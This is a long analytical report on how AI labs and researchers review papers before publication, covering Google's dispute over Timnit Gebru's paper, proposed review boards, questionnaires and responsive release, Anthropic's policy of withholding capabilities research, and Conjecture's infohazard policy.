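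Dean gave Google's account in a 3 December email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' feedback. A "cross functional team" then reviewed it under the regular process and found that it did not meet Google's bar for publication. Dean wrote that the authors had ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias, and that they had received feedback explaining the decision.

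Dean agrees with Gebru's supporters that the approval took a day, but they disagree about whether that was unusual. According to Vice, a letter from the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change cited internal data showing that most reviews happened right before the deadline and 41% happened after it. These figures come from campaigners on Gebru's side and don't show what happened to the other late papers. But if the figures are right, Google was enforcing a rule that its researchers often broke.

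Lateness also explains only why a review took place after submission. Kacholia's order came six weeks after the approval, while Dean said the company needed two weeks for a review, and missing citations are normally a reason to revise a paper. Gebru said that the authors were already planning revisions and that the 27 November date had nothing to do with the conference's schedule.

Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document containing the objections and told him to read it to her but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, which Simonite cites, the document proposed no specific edits. Its unnamed writers complained that the authors treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They also claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

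Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had retracted it or removed the names. On 1 December Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition. The same day she sent colleagues the email that Platformer published, in which she accused the company of silencing marginalized voices.

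Google refused the offer and ended Gebru's employment the next day. Kacholia cited parts of Gebru's email to colleagues as unfit for a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Her offer is the best evidence that she cared about the procedure apart from the paper, since she was willing to give up credit for the paper to get an account of the review.

Dean wrote in his email that he and Megan Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision, but the email doesn't show who persuaded them. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable, and Simonite could not determine who first wanted it stopped or why. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

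### Notice, reasons, appeal and the mixing of two reviews

Google's two-week rule set a deadline for authors, but neither Dean's email nor Gebru's mentions one for reviewers. Without a reviewer deadline, authors can't tell whether silence means approval, and may learn of an objection only after submitting their paper to a conference. A lab worried about acceleration risk would be unwise to treat silence as consent, since it can't take back a published paper. It could set a date by which reviewers must object or ask for more time, so that a paper isn't withheld simply because nobody answers.

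According to Simonite, Google didn't hand over the objections because managers feared Gebru would spread them around the company. A lab might have a better reason with a capability-sensitive paper, because a written explanation of why a method is valuable could help a competitor catch up. But the authors already know the method, so the lab could give them the reasons in writing and restrict further circulation, leaving out only confidential information they don't already have, such as a product plan. Authors who have only heard the objections read aloud will find it hard to answer them or to check later whether reviewers treated a similar paper the same way.

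Gebru also had no obvious person to appeal to. Dean ran the research division and had helped make the decision, so she would have been asking him to overrule himself. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors could usually work through managers' objections. But this depends on the managers' goodwill, and Gebru had already clashed with them over the treatment of women and minorities.

The hardest problem was that Google mixed a scientific judgment with a corporate one. Dean publicly objected to missing research, which authors can add. But more citations wouldn't necessarily address the complaint that the paper was too bleak about a technology Google was selling. Gebru, whose paper had 128 references, told MIT Technology Review, "This is not peer review." The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, which doesn't prove Dean's criticisms wrong but makes scientific quality a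 less convincing reason for retraction.

A company can separate scientific review from corporate objections by letting researchers judge the science and having someone else state the objections openly. It can also keep its business staff largely out of publication decisions. When Gebru worked at Microsoft, she co-wrote a study showing that face-analysis software from Microsoft and other companies performed poorly on Black women, and she gave her bosses little warning. A product manager asked her about it, and Microsoft's research division then promoted press coverage of the study on its homepage. Full separation would work less well for capability-sensitive papers, because the people who can best estimate a method's value to a rival often work on the company's own models.

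### What Google changed in 2021

Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure in February 2021. It declined to disclose the findings but promised to streamline research publishing, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). In a memo that Bloomberg reviewed and NDTV reported, Dean admitted that the process had too many intersecting parts and that it wasn't always clear which research counted as sensitive. He promised a single process from start to finish, with guidance on "who is accountable at each step". According to press reports from that month, Google also planned a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting.

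These promises did more to clear up confusion about the steps than to address authors' lack of power. Naming an accountable person would have answered one of Gebru's questions. Dean's plan, as quoted, gave authors no right to see objections in writing or to appeal. A questionnaire might make decisions more consistent if particular answers led to fixed levels of scrutiny, but not if each reviewer could interpret the answers freely.

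A Google source told Simonite that, under the reform, future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Covering commercial topics brings this closer to a review of capability-sensitive papers, and Google's publication rules of 2023 and 2025 went further in that direction.

Google said only that it had updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency" in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), without describing the steps, the reviewers or any questionnaire. The same document is much more specific about who makes decisions on products and by what rule. One committee that vets custom AI deals for Google's cloud business has four senior executives, who must all agree. Another committee rejected a creditworthiness product in 2019 and re-examined that decision in mid-2020. The Advanced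 Technology Review Council decided that research on large language models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should launch no such model without a full review.

In June 2022 Google declined to say whether it had changed the research review, according to Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022), although Google had already claimed in a progress update that it had. Alex Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI team, told the publication that approval was still arduous and "arbitrary", and that a paper's reception varied greatly with the reviewer. Hanna had left to join Gebru's new research institute and is not a neutral witness, but she had worked at Google for a year after Dean promised the reform.

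## 2019–2023: proposals for a written review procedure

Alex Hanna complained that a paper's reception at Google depended on who reviewed it. An obvious remedy is a written procedure with set questions and named reviewers, and several people outside the large labs proposed versions of one between 2019 and 2023. Most of them were concerned with misuse or ethical harm. The most detailed proposal, from 2023, also covers acceleration risk.

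### Why journals and conferences can't do the job

Some sciences leave part of this work to journals. The American Society for Microbiology, for example, requires peer reviewers to alert editors if someone could use a paper's findings to do harm. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) considered a similar role for the field's editors, who could reject a dangerous paper or require a delay.

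He saw two obstacles. Companies do research without any academic publication process, and researchers anywhere can post a paper on a preprint server without thorough review. He cited an article whose authors had asked mathematicians what they would do with a dangerous algorithm, such as a fast way to break encryption. They typically answered that they would post it online immediately: "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do."

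Conferences have some power over what gets published. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to state the wider impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. But a rejection doesn't remove a preprint. If a lab posts the data-ordering paper in May and a conference rejects it in September, followers have already had the method for four months.

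Hagendorff proposed a separate path to publication, alongside preprints and ordinary peer review. Someone would assess a paper's risks before any of it became public, and the outcome could be full publication, staged publication, distribution to selected readers or no publication. Only a company can make sure that all of its own research papers go through this assessment.

Authors can also assess the risk themselves. In 2019 the creators of Pluribus, a program that beats professionals at six-player poker, released only an informal outline of its code, because the "risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". They may well have been right, since the program could have ruined online poker. But they were judging their own work, and they gave their reason in half a sentence. Hagendorff warns that scientists who want to publish may play down the risks.

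### What researchers said they would support

A review procedure is easier to run if researchers accept it. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. It ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, a few weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

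One survey question was whether machine learning institutions, including companies, "should practice pre-publication review". This meant a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publishing work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to affect the outcome, for instance by keeping part of the research private. Respondents were to consider how much of researchers' time this would take.

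Of the 373 people who answered, 20% agreed strongly and 39% somewhat, while 33% disagreed and 6% didn't know. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research and among those who wanted it to have higher priority. This correlation doesn't show that teaching researchers about safety would increase their support.

The 59% supported a fairly mild form of review. The definition includes no outside reviewer and gives nobody a veto over the authors. It also concerns ethical implications, and a researcher willing to discuss surveillance might still object to a company withholding an efficient training method because rivals could use it.

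Another result from the same survey suggests that many would. Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of the methods every time, and 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI's approach to GPT-2, publishing the method and holding back the larger models, fits these preferences well. But a reviewer worried about acceleration would want to withhold the method, which is what researchers most want to share.

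### Montreal's record of rejected papers

In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, held a dinner where guests acted as a review panel and debated whether to publish an invented paper along with its code, training data and model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute ran two workshops with the Partnership in May 2020, and the institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) came partly out of them. The Partnership issued its own recommendations on publication in 2021.

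The institute was writing mainly for journals and conferences, but its most useful idea would suit a lab. It proposed keeping a record of papers that reviewers had rejected as too risky, including the subfield and the authors' institution and demographic details, the last to check that reviewers weren't discriminating. A lab could add the reviewer's reason and note whether another group later published the same result. After a few years, the lab could see whether its reviewers treated similar papers alike and how often they had withheld a result that was published elsewhere within months.

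The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also sketched a way to score risk. Reviewers start from a list of possible harms, each weighted by severity. Each reviewer scores every harm from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results. If the average of the reviewers' totals is above a set number, the paper is rejected, sent to a panel of outside experts or held to stricter conditions.

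Suppose three reviewers score the data-ordering paper on two harms, helping careless developers (weight 10) and helping criminals (weight 6), and the limit for the average score is 38. The first reviewer gives likelihoods of 4 and 1, the second 1 and 1, and the third 3 and 2. Multiplying each likelihood by its weight and adding the results gives totals of 46, 16 and 42. The average is 34.7, so the paper passes even though two of the three totals are over the limit. If the weight for careless developers were 12, the average would be 40 and the paper would fail. The scores are useful for showing where reviewers disagree, but the people who set the weights decide many of the cases.

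The institute suggested that publishers track false positives, meaning harmless papers that the method flags, and adjust the method over time. False positives are hard to identify when nobody outside the organization has read the paper. The best evidence that such a paper was harmless would be another group publishing the same result with no ill effects.

One of the institute's recommendations was that authors publish the negative results that led to their positive ones, with extra pages allowed for them. This is good scientific practice, but it would make acceleration worse. For the data-ordering paper, it would mean publishing the thirty-nine orderings that failed.

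### A board of safety staff

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues proposed that each lab set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member each from its technical safety team, its governance team (which works on policy and long-term risks) and its security team. They based the idea partly on the US government's biosecurity advisory board, known for its intervention over research on H5N1 bird flu.

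In Wasil and colleagues' example, five volunteers from these teams read a paper's abstract and skim the relevant sections, and can then exempt it from further review. Otherwise they read the whole paper, consider the consequences of sharing it, and send the lab's leaders a written recommendation to publish it, not publish it, or publish it with changes such as cutting details of training. The leaders make the final decision in this example, but Wasil and colleagues let each lab choose whether the board's decisions are binding.

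The quick screening keeps the workload down, but a paper that needs full review could easily get past it. The board would surely keep the data-ordering paper for full review if its abstract announced a 30% saving in compute. But if safety researchers wrote the paper and described it as a way to train small test models with less compute, a volunteer with ten other abstracts to read might let it skip full review.

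Wasil and colleagues encourage researchers to approach the board before they write a paper, and especially before a large training run. This would do little about chance discoveries, because nobody can report them in advance.

The board also doesn't have to include anyone from the teams that train the lab's largest models, even though those teams know best how valuable a method is. Wasil and colleagues ask the board to weigh corporate interests alongside catastrophic risk. Unless the board writes up the two separately, it risks repeating Google's mistake with Gebru's paper.

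### The questionnaire

Before a major decision to publish, the researchers would answer ten questions, most of which also apply to releasing a model. The lab's leaders would read the answers, and the board could too. The table lists shortened versions of the questions, with answers an honest team might write about the data-ordering paper.

| Question from Wasil and colleagues | Possible answer |
|---|---|
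| What harm could the work, its release or the attention it gets do, and can we reduce it? | Anyone who can pay for a large training run gets more for the money. Cutting the settings would slow down some of them. |
| How might our decision raise or lower catastrophic risk? If release led to a disaster, what might have happened? | A developer with no safety staff trained a dangerous model sooner than it could have otherwise. |
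| Does the work speed up the race to powerful AI? If another group released it and we didn't have it, would we move faster? | Yes. We would test it within a week. |
| How will the public react, and could the work feed hype? | Few people outside the field will notice. |
| What if every group released this kind of work? | Training costs would fall everywhere. |
| How much would incautious developers gain? | As much as anyone else with the same budget. |
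| What are the intended benefits? | Safety researchers could afford more test models. |
| Could a more limited release provide them? | We could give the method to a few safety groups under contract. |
| Have we consulted outsiders, or asked colleagues to attack our plan? | Not yet. |
| Anything else? | We don't know if the saving holds for larger models. |

The researchers then propose what to release, to whom, when, how and why, and explain how they would prevent leaks and monitor the effects. Wasil and colleagues suggest an AI incident with 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in economic losses as a possible benchmark for a catastrophe.

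The most useful question for judging acceleration risk is whether the team would change its own plans if another group released the work. The team can answer from what it knows, whereas it could only guess what a rival would do with the method. The answer can still mislead at a leading lab, which may already have an equally good method. Such a lab might truthfully answer no about a result that would save a follower a year, so reviewers also need the question about incautious developers to identify these results.

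The answers aren't scored, and no rule turns them into a decision. Two boards could read this table and reasonably disagree, with one approving the paper for its safety benefits and the other withholding it. But each would have to explain its decision using the same ten answers, so someone could compare the explanations later.

Wasil and colleagues support the questionnaire with reviews of research on checklists in medicine, which found that checklists can help staff spot risks, improve communication and reduce fatal complications. This evidence is only moderately good, because surgical checklists mostly contain steps that a nurse can observe, while most of these questions call for a forecast. The researchers answering the questions also wrote the paper and want to publish it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that people may fill in the form as a formality or to justify a decision they have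 already made, and that a completed form can give a false sense of safety.

### Proving priority without publishing

The last proposal deals with credit. When Robert Hooke discovered the law of springs in the seventeenth century, he first published it as an anagram, ceiiinosssttuv. Nobody could read it, but he could later unscramble it as *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force") and prove that he had known the law all along. (Wasil and colleagues, who tell the story, give a different Latin sentence that doesn't fit the letters.)

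A digital timestamp serves the same purpose. In a common method, the lab runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and puts the string on a dated public record. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the string. When the lab publishes the file, anyone can run the same function on it and check that the strings match.

Wasil and colleagues describe a procedure they call responsive release. Researchers write up a potentially dangerous finding, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short statement of why they are holding it back. If another team publishes the same or a sufficiently similar finding, the lab publishes its own paper and the statement. If nobody does within a set time, the researchers may publish anyway. A team that thinks its paper would do more good than harm, perhaps because it helps safety research,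 can appeal for an exemption, and the board could rule on the appeal.

Suppose the board recommends responsive release for the data-ordering paper, and the leaders agree and set a two-year limit. Under the simple model used earlier for embargoes, with a single follower that needs a year on average and publishes as soon as it succeeds, the paper would stay in the repository for about ten months on average. A fixed two-year embargo would delay the follower no longer than responsive release would, but it would make the authors wait the full 24 months. Responsive release therefore gives the same protection with less than half the average wait for the authors.

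That calculation depends on the follower publishing. If the follower keeps the result secret, the paper stays unpublished for two years, even though withholding it protects nothing once the follower has the method. If every lab adopts responsive release, each may hold the same discovery in its own repository while waiting for another to publish it. The labs would then release it only when the time limit expired, so the limit matters more than the proposal suggests.

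The phrase "sufficiently similar" would also cause arguments, as Wasil and colleagues admit. Suppose a university group publishes a data ordering that saves 15% but omits most of its settings. The lab's researchers will say that the method is already public. But their own paper would double the saving and supply the missing settings, so publishing it would still help followers a lot. The lab could instead publish a short version that claims priority and withholds the settings.

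### Objections and replies

The board's members would work for the company whose papers they judge. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who knows the leaders want to publish may expect retaliation for recommending against it. They want leaders to support the board publicly and discuss disagreements openly. This protection is weak because it comes from the same leaders the reviewer fears. The opposite pressure seems at least as likely at a lab that has stopped publishing for commercial reasons, where a reviewer might hesitate to call a valuable paper safe to publish.

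Outside reviewers would have less to fear than employees. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed panels of third-party experts, and Wasil and colleagues let the board consult outsiders and suggest that an external organisation could eventually run it. A lab will object that each extra reader may leak the paper. In another context, Wasil and colleagues calculate the risk of a leak if each person who knows a secret has a 99.5% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 people leaks it is about 39%. (They print 60%, which is roughly the chance that nobody does.) On the same assumption, the chance that at least one of five outside reviewers leaks the paper is only about 2.5%. If a hundred employees already know the method, the reviewers add little to the risk, provided that they are as careful as the staff and don't also advise a competitor.

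The time needed for review looks manageable. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the board a deadline of about two weeks, whereas Google's reviewers never gave authors a deadline. They counted 18 publications on OpenAI's research page for 2022, and expected a board to choose only 3 to 10 major decisions for full review. DeepMind published far more, but they thought few of its papers mattered for catastrophic risk. These estimates of the reviewers' workload don't include the much longer delay to a paper that the board recommends holding back.

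The Montreal AI Ethics Institute defended slower publication in general. It argued that readers would have more time to absorb new work and that authors would be more careful if a rejection delayed them by months. The argument makes more sense for a conference that receives many hasty submissions than for a finished paper in a private repository, because nobody outside the lab can read that paper.

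Harm to careers is a harder problem. Hagendorff points out that science rewards people with long publication lists, so holding back a paper for safety's sake hurts the researcher's career. A timestamp recovers some of the credit once the paper appears, although Wasil and colleagues expect that citations and press coverage would be split with the other team. Until then, a junior researcher applying for a job elsewhere has only a string of characters to show, and can't expect a hiring committee to count it. The lab could reward withheld work in its own promotions, but that only helps people who stay.

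The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also considered whether strict rules would create a "black market" in which authors release rejected work by other routes. It thought this unlikely, because researchers' careers depend on recognised journals and conferences. The mathematicians who would post a code-breaking algorithm at once give some reason to doubt that conclusion. The danger is smaller at a company, because an employee who posts a withheld paper may lose her job, but she can still take the idea to a rival.

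Finally, nobody outside the lab could check whether it was following any of these proposals. Wasil and colleagues call each of their own proposals "gameable" and say they all rely partly on labs' genuine commitment. For example, a lab could say it had a board while ignoring the board's advice. Hagendorff wanted a state agency for AI that would, among other things, manage dangerous knowledge. This would be a real outside check, but a government would have to be willing to create it.

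An easier check would combine two of the proposals. If a lab published a timestamp for each paper it withheld, outsiders could count the papers without learning what they contained. When a paper was finally released, they could see how long the lab had held it. If the timestamp also covered the lab's reason for withholding the paper, they could read the reason it gave at the time. A lab could cheat by leaving papers out, but it would then lose its proof that it got those results first, which gives its researchers a reason to insist on the timestamp.

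### What labs already had

Parts of such a procedure existed before 2023. DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Wasil and colleagues cite it as a sign that their proposed board would fit with existing practice, and they thought the board's new element was its focus on long-term catastrophic risk. Google had planned a risk questionnaire in 2021.

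The fullest published policy came from Conjecture, a small AI company. Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release his replication of GPT-2, co-wrote it. The policy classifies information as secret (for named individuals), private (for a defined group) or public, and staff learn only what is relevant to their work. Wasil and colleagues knew of no other major lab that had disclosed a similar policy by 2023. All three examples predate the proposed board, questionnaire and repository, so none is evidence that a lab adopted them.

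## From 2023: Anthropic's rule against publishing capabilities research

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had all signed the GPT-2 announcement. In *Core views on AI safety*, an essay on the company's strategy published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote of research that makes AI systems more capable that "we generally don't publish this kind of work", and explained that it didn't want to make AI capabilities improve faster. The sentence was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026.

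Anthropic's rule is more specific than the forecast in OpenAI's Charter because it names a kind of research and a danger, acceleration risk. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, but the essay gives no example of one. The rule covers only publication, so Anthropic can still use unpublished methods in its products, and competitors can see how well those products perform.

According to the essay, several of Anthropic's founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that AI systems improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them on more data. Those results helped justify the training of GPT-3, which the same team led. OpenAI published the scaling laws in 2020. A reviewer applying the 2023 rule would have had good grounds to keep them private.

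### The three categories

Anthropic sorts its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. The rule covers only capabilities.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks of any kind. Anthropic's examples include making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The invented data-ordering paper would count as capabilities research.

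Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Anthropic also includes its work on reducing bias in this category, and it acknowledges that such methods are often commercially valuable.

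Alignment science examines whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether those methods will still work on more capable systems. It includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms people can understand, and research that tries to trace a model's answers back to its training data. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team that builds defences and alignment science to a red team that looks for holes in them.

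These definitions depend mostly on the researchers' aims, but acceleration risk depends on how readers can use the result. If researchers found the data-ordering method while working on safety, it would still make language models more efficient, which is one of Anthropic's own examples of capabilities research. Improving the reinforcement learning step of RLHF raises the same problem. Even the research on scaling laws was partly motivated by safety, because Anthropic's founders wanted AI systems that could read and write so that they could experiment with human values.

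Anthropic notes that some of its work on honesty falls on the border between alignment capabilities and alignment science. The rule applies to neither category, so this border doesn't affect publication. The border with capabilities research matters much more, and the essay discusses it only in connection with RLHF.

### What an Anthropic researcher said about the review

A reader raised this problem in the discussion of the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and suggested that Anthropic should also keep some of its alignment capabilities and interpretability research private. The Anthropic researcher who replied was presumably Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research, because the reader thanked him as "Chris". The exchange probably dates from soon after the essay, because the reader described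 a February 2023 paper as just published.

"We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish," the researcher wrote. He said Anthropic weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration. Difficult cases go through a "formal infohazard review procedure".

The reply makes Anthropic's practice look stricter than the essay does. A reader of the essay could easily conclude that Anthropic publishes everything except capabilities research. According to the reply, Anthropic keeps capabilities papers private by default and doesn't assume that any other paper is safe to publish.

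The researcher didn't say who takes part in the infohazard review, who decides that a case is difficult, or how large the safety benefit must be. He gave no figures for how many papers the review had stopped or changed. He also didn't say whether authors see the reasons for a decision or can appeal it, or whether anyone keeps a record that later reviewers can consult.

He said it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish. That is a fair reason to keep some of the criteria private. If Anthropic announced that it was withholding papers on data ordering, labs trying to catch up would know what to research. But nobody could train a better model by learning who chairs the review, how many papers it considered last year or whether an author can appeal. Gebru's dispute with Google was largely about this sort of information, and Google's reasons for withholding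 it had nothing to do with speeding up AI progress.

Thresholds matter because two careful reviewers can weigh the same paper and disagree. Suppose both think a paper has a 50% chance of saving safety researchers four months, an expected gain of two months. They also agree that if the paper helps capabilities researchers at all, it will save them a year. One reviewer puts the chance of that at 10%, an expected acceleration of 1.2 months, and votes to publish. The other puts it at 20%, an expected acceleration of 2.4 months, and votes to withhold. Neither has much evidence for choosing between 10% and 20%. The reviewers might also dispute the calculation's assumption that a month of safety progress makes up for a month of acceleration.

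This account relies on one employee's forum comment. The comment is good evidence that Anthropic had, or at least claimed to have, an infohazard procedure in 2023, and the employee had probably dealt with that procedure. It doesn't show how the procedure works now.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a hard case for the rule because it improves products as well as safety. Anthropic described the method in a paper in December 2022. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then compares pairs of answers by the same principles. Its judgments replace many of those people would otherwise make, so a lab can train a model to refuse harmful requests with far less human labour.

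Anthropic classes Constitutional AI as alignment capabilities, so the rule doesn't cover it. Elsewhere in the same essay, Anthropic warns that using AI in AI research could make the transition to very powerful systems "especially swift". One early sign it gives is that Constitutional AI has reduced Anthropic's dependence on human feedback. Anthropic therefore cites its own published safety method as an example of the process the rule is meant to avoid speeding up.

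In the essay, Anthropic argues that RLHF was safety research. Most of its reasons would also support publication, though it doesn't defend publishing Constitutional AI in particular. Anthropic says it couldn't have developed Constitutional AI or its other recent methods without RLHF. It also says such training makes models more honest and more willing to accept correction, so that they can help with safety research. Its last reason is that if alignment work makes models more valuable to customers, other developers may invest more in it.

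The argument about investment works only if other developers learn about the method, so it favours publishing. But the argument is strongest for the methods that improve products the most. Better products earn more money, some of which pays for larger models. So the commercial value that Anthropic counts as a safety benefit also accelerates AI development.

Which effect is larger depends on what rivals would have done without the paper. If they would have sold equally capable but less safe products, the paper made those products safer with little downside. If they couldn't have turned their models into useful products without it, the paper sped up the whole industry.

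The reader on LessWrong saw a further inconsistency. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. The reader argued that much of Claude's usefulness probably came from RLHF and related training, so Anthropic was already treating the results of alignment capabilities research as too risky to share.

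The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic held back a model and this report is about papers. OpenAI had drawn the same distinction with GPT-2. But a well-funded lab trying to catch up gains more from a method than from access to another lab's chatbot. If acceleration was a good reason to hold back Claude, it was also a reason to closely review papers on how to train it.

### Interpretability and the Hyena architecture

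The same reader's other example concerned alignment science, which seems the least likely of Anthropic's categories to help a competitor. Hyena is a language model design from a Stanford laboratory, meant to rival the transformer, which most large language models use. Its creators wanted it to handle much longer texts and use much less compute in training. According to the reader, they cited several results from Transformer Circuits, the series in which Anthropic publishes interpretability research, as motivation for their theory and design. The reader also quoted them as saying that the work "wouldn't have been possible without inspiring progress on" mechanistic interpretability, among other things.

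*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) thanks colleagues, funders and the companies that provided computing power in its formal acknowledgements, which don't mention interpretability.

Interpretability research could help capabilities work. If an interpretability team works out which mechanism lets a transformer pick up a pattern from earlier in a text, a designer can check whether an architecture that needs less compute has an equivalent. The team's paper doesn't have to mention efficiency, so a reviewer who looked for training tricks would find none and would probably approve it. MIRI had the same worry in 2018, when it compared its own research to probability theory.

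A generous credit is weak evidence of how much the research contributed. Hyena's creators might have reached the same design a few months later, or by trial and error. Still, the example shows why Anthropic would be wise not to assume that alignment science is safe to publish.

Safety researchers were divided on what to do about cases like this. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected the arguments and asked several researchers for their opinions. They concluded that there is no general answer and that the decision depends mainly on how much a result helps alignment relative to capabilities. They recommended showing the riskier results to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

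One argument for publishing is based on the relative sizes of the interpretability and capabilities fields. Suppose that 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a paper saves each group 100 person-months of work. Interpretability then advances by a month and capabilities by about seven hours. This is a strong argument for papers that help both groups about equally. It's much weaker for a paper that leads to a more efficient architecture, because everyone who trains a model can use the architecture, and the savings grow with the industry's spending on compute.

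A commenter on the post added that interpretability needs good software as well as insights, and that software improves when thousands of people use it and complain about it. The commenter thought advancing capabilities by six months would be worth it if every developer could then look inside its own models and did so. Another commenter replied that developers might use the same understanding to build more powerful systems that nobody understood.

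One argument against publishing is that people who understand a system can usually improve it. Hobbhahn and Chan conceded that interpretability had so far produced very few capability gains, and that most advances had come from broad ideas and trial and error. But they thought this might only mean that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help with either safety or capabilities. One contributor, Lucius, thought safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected that anyone who could do that would also have a high chance of making models much more capable.

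If he is right, a reviewer can learn little from years of harmless publications about the first really successful one. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warned that a few decisions will have most of the impact, so five minor papers that caused no harm are poor evidence about a major one. This is a problem for case-by-case review because reviewers naturally gain confidence from earlier cases that went well.

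The other contributors disagreed about how much this mattered. Richard, who gave only his first name, would publish almost everything and considered the issue a low priority. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought trying to predict indirect effects was too difficult and would paralyse people. His question is easy for a reviewer to use, but a reviewer who relied on it would approve the kind of paper that Hyena's creators reportedly found so helpful.

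Stephen Casper, another contributor, argued that work too risky to publish is often better not done at all. Anthropic does nearly the opposite, carrying out capabilities research and keeping the results to itself. Nate Soares of MIRI would ideally have had interpretability researchers share results freely within a closed community and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A frontier lab would find it hard to keep that promise. If Anthropic withholds an interpretability result, the people training its next model can still read it.

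### Findings about a lab's own progress

The rule is also hard to apply to a report that contains no method. Suppose a lab measures how much its models speed up its own researchers, and wants to publish the figure with a short description of the tasks the models do. Nobody could train a model from this, but followers would learn that the investment pays off, which is the "four minute mile" effect again. In the essay, Anthropic promises to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it publishes nothing about how it achieved them.

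Anthropic also has a safety reason to publish such a report. It says in the essay that if safety is close to impossible, its role will be to provide evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm", so that the world can prevent the development of dangerous AI. A government deciding whether to intervene would want to know if AI was speeding up its own development. But a competitor that saw the same evidence might buy more chips.

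Redaction, which Anthropic later used in its risk reports, suits this case better than withholding. The public needs to know how large the speed-up is and how the lab measured it. A competitor would learn more from how the lab divides work between people and models, and the lab could cut that part. Some competitors might still learn enough from the size of the speed-up alone. A lab could also redact a description of how it trains a model's behavior, publishing the principles it wants the model to follow and removing the training settings.

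### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture, the small company whose classification of secrets was described earlier, had already published a much more explicit procedure. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which reproduces an internal document, applies only to information that could advance the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The policy explicitly excludes threats to the company's reputation, so reviewers who follow it, unlike Google's, can't cite bad publicity as a reason for secrecy.

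The policy lists five things that employees should presume to be infohazards. The table applies each of them to the data-ordering method.

| What employees should not disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Code that trains networks faster | The program that sorts the training data |
| A new technique that does so | The method section of the paper |
| A specific theory that leads to such techniques | An explanation of why models should see easy data first |
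| That Conjecture has used a technique already in the literature to train networks faster | After another group publishes the method, an engineer mentions that it works |
| That Conjecture is interested in using such a technique | A job advertisement asks for experience with data ordering |

The last two entries go well beyond Anthropic's rule because they cover techniques that anyone can already read about. Conjecture included them because a company's interest in a technique draws attention to it. Many published techniques never prove useful, so learning which ones a serious lab uses could save a follower a lot of experiments.

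At the start of a project, its leader and an "appointed infohazard coordinator", initially Connor Leahy, decide together whether it should be secret, private or public. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress should start as secrets. Each secret project has a document that lists who knows about it and what they may tell others.

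Under Conjecture's policy, moving a project from secret to private requires the agreement of the coordinator and every project member. Making it public requires every member to agree again and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company to approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. It named four safety researchers as examples of people it was considering, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

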